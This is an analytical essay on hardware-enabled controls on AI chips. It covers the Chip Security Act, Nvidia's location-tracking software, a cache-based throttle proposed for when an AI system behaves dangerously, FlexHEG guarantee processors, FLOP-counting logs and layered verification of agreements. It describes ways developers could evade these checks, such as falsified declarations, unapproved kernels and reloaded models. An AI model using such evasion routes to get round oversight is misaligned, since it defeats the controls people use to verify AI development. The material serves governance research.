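Reports of the bill differ on whether it requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a congressional press release, says it does, while ZDNet Korea says it requires neither tracking nor remote shutdown. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition of "chip security mechanism" that covers software, firmware and hardware, as well as periodic inspections of the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose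 among these options and have a year to impose a requirement on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection. The concern is reasonable, but the department could make the visits unannounced.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it, though they never put this in writing.

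Nvidia's actions have since supported Foster's account. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require its "neocloud" customers outside the US, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement came in early December 2026, the same week that congressional leaders finished clearing the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

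Nvidia required Fleet Intelligence before any law did, which shows how fast a dominant vendor can act. But the requirement doesn't cover every foreign buyer, and a smuggler who has already moved a chip to China won't install the software. Fleet Intelligence could help most by making honest data centres easy to check, which would leave inspectors more time for the others.

### Slowing the chip down

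A chip could also have a built-in way to slow itself down. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues propose this mainly as a response to an AI system that starts behaving dangerously. Shutting down the whole chip would stop everyone else's work too, and would be a drastic step if nobody was sure there was a threat.

Their design restricts the chip's memory system instead of its arithmetic units. Three of its four controls set the size, delay and bandwidth of the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the multiprocessors share. The fourth sets the rate at which each multiprocessor can read its own fast memory. Reducing the effective size of the L2 cache to an eighth cut the speed of reading prompts by 80% but hardly affected text generation. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed text generation but hardly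 affected the reading of prompts. Performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

All these figures come from a simulation of an A100 running inference, so they don't show how much the controls would slow a training run. They also depend on how the kernels use memory. Ma and Forzani got similar results with several standard kernels, but those kernels were written for a chip with a full-sized cache. A developer who expected throttling could choose smaller tiles or reuse data differently, as FlashAttention does to avoid slow memory, and the loss might then be well below 80%. Even with an 80% loss, an operator with five times as many chips could do the same amount of work.

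The throttle needs either a signed command from outside or an on-chip detector that recognises dangerous behaviour. Ma and Forzani leave the detector to other researchers. The circuits are small, but only the vendor can add them, and only to new chips.

### A second processor

Each of these controls relies on the vendor's own chip or software to enforce the rule. Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") adds a separate guarantee processor that outsiders can inspect. A sealed enclosure protects it from tampering. If a workload follows the agreed rules, the processor signs a certificate of compliance without revealing the model. In stronger versions, it can also block workloads that break the rules, and nobody can change the rules without approval from several parties.

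Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for the guarantee processor. Data moving between servers passes through this card, so the processor can inspect and block it. Several companies make such cards, and a data centre can replace them without redesigning the AI chip, so the hardware could work with chips from different vendors. Ansari notes that nobody has yet published how much performance is lost when everything going in and out of a chip is checked. Petrie and Aarne estimate one part of this loss, saying that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

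### Declaring the computation

The guarantee processor has access to data and matrix operations, but it also has to determine what they are for. In the version Petrie and Aarne most want to develop, the developer declares a compute graph, which lists every operation and data transfer and the blocks of data each one uses and produces. For an attention layer, the graph would show the multiplication of the queries and keys, the softmax and the multiplication by the values.

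A developer can declare the whole graph in advance if the steps are always the same. A mixture-of-experts model selects each token's route during the calculation, so the developer would have to declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would check the growing log against the rules.

The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the operations to catch false declarations. Petrie and Aarne want it to be about as fast as one multiprocessor of a Blackwell chip, or roughly 0.5% as fast as the whole chip. It could then recompute about one result in 200. If a developer falsified 1,000 results, the processor would have a 99% chance of checking at least one of them, but with ten false results the chance would be only about 5%. Rounding differences would also make it harder to compare the recomputed results with the originals, as they do in other reruns.

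Hand-written kernels make the declarations much harder to check. FlashAttention never stores the full set of scores, so the guarantee processor can't look up those intermediate results. Kernels that start transfers in the middle of their arithmetic, as on Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, don't fit a graph that treats arithmetic and transfers as separate steps.

Someone therefore has to translate each kernel into the graph's language. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the language and its checks would take about 20 person-years, and building the translation tools another four. Four person-years looks optimistic, because the tools would have to cover several vendors and keep up with kernels that researchers rewrite for each generation of chips.

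The size of the log could also be a problem. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs ten kernels per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of log every second. Ten is probably far too low. If a model has 60 layers, runs five kernels in each layer for every token, and generates 50 tokens per second for each user, each chip that takes part in every layer would run 15,000 kernels per second. Most entries would be nearly identical and compress well, but the guarantee processor would still have to read them.

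### An approved framework

The guarantee processor's job is easier if developers can reach the chip only through an approved framework. The framework could leave out functions the rules forbid, or require the developer to enter the model's size before training begins. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch, but warn that its code was not written to resist deliberate attacks.

A hand-written kernel bypasses these restrictions, so the framework would have to ban such kernels or accept only approved ones. A ban would leave developers with the kernels that PyTorch generates, which are much slower than the best hand-written ones. Approval would preserve the speed, but a reviewer would have to examine every new version for every kind of chip.

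Delays in approval would hurt new software stacks most. AMD, for example, had to replace many kernels quickly to make DeepSeek V4 Pro usable. Nvidia's mature libraries would need fewer urgent changes, so a strict approval system could strengthen the company's position even if the rules treated every vendor equally.

### Counting FLOP across several chips

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail: a limit on the total computation behind a model. The difficulty is that chips pass results back and forth, so simply adding up their totals would count some of the work more than once. Their method keeps a separate entry for each chip:

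1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor opens a log with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds the chip's own operations to that entry.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving guarantee processor copies any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

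Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back. A single running total would count A's operations twice, adding A's 2,000 to the 3,000 reported by B to get 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, little compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

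A developer might try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor records a hash of all data that comes in from outside. Either an auditor has to confirm that the data are genuine, or the developer has to wait before using them. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a wait of three months, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take ten runs and nine waits, or more than two years.

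The log solves double counting, but the first count on each chip is still difficult. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's activity counters, the code of its kernels or its power draw. Activity counters also count recomputation, counting from the code requires reading every hand-written kernel correctly, and power draw is too imprecise. The log can also miss work whose results a chip never passes on, such as discarded samples of synthetic data, which the EU's guidelines count.

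### One vendor's controls or several independent layers

Petrie's licence could reach many chips quickly because Nvidia makes so many of them and could write the firmware, sign it and install it on every new GPU. But even if every Nvidia chip needed a licence, at least a third of the world's installed AI computing capacity would be unaffected, based on Bruegel's estimate of Nvidia's share. A US law could extend the requirement to AMD and other American vendors, each of which would have to build its own version, but Huawei could ignore it.

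The controls could also drive customers away, though this depends on what they could buy before. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that reliable controls might let governments relax export restrictions. A Chinese company that can't otherwise get an H200 might accept one with a licence. A cloud company in Brazil that could already buy the same chip freely would gain nothing, and a foreign regulator would be able to switch off its chips. This would give the company another reason to try a rival stack. A location check is much less of a threat, because it doesn't stop the chip from working.

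Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose spreading the job over six largely independent layers, so that a failure in one doesn't ruin the whole system. They drew on 18 interviews with experts, and their proposal covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The layers would depend on the make of chip to different degrees:

| Layer | Source of evidence | What a new make of chip would probably require |
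|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Records that the chip keeps of its own work | A secure design from that vendor |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable connections and a way to interpret the kernels |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical measurements, with partial reruns | New reference measurements and software for the reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Almost nothing |
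| Interviews | Answers from staff | Almost nothing |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Very little |

An inspector can attach network taps and sensors to chips from any company, but still needs software specific to those chips. Baker and colleagues list two parts of this as unsolved: proving from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work, and predicting the best utilisation and power draw a given workload should have. Both are harder when the software stack's kernels change every month.

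The layers that rely on people avoid this problem and need little new technology, but a government that wanted to break an agreement could choose a small, loyal team that might keep the secret. None of the six layers needs the ability to switch off a chip, so they give customers less reason to change vendor than a licence would. Governments would still have to agree on how to respond to a suspicious result. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.
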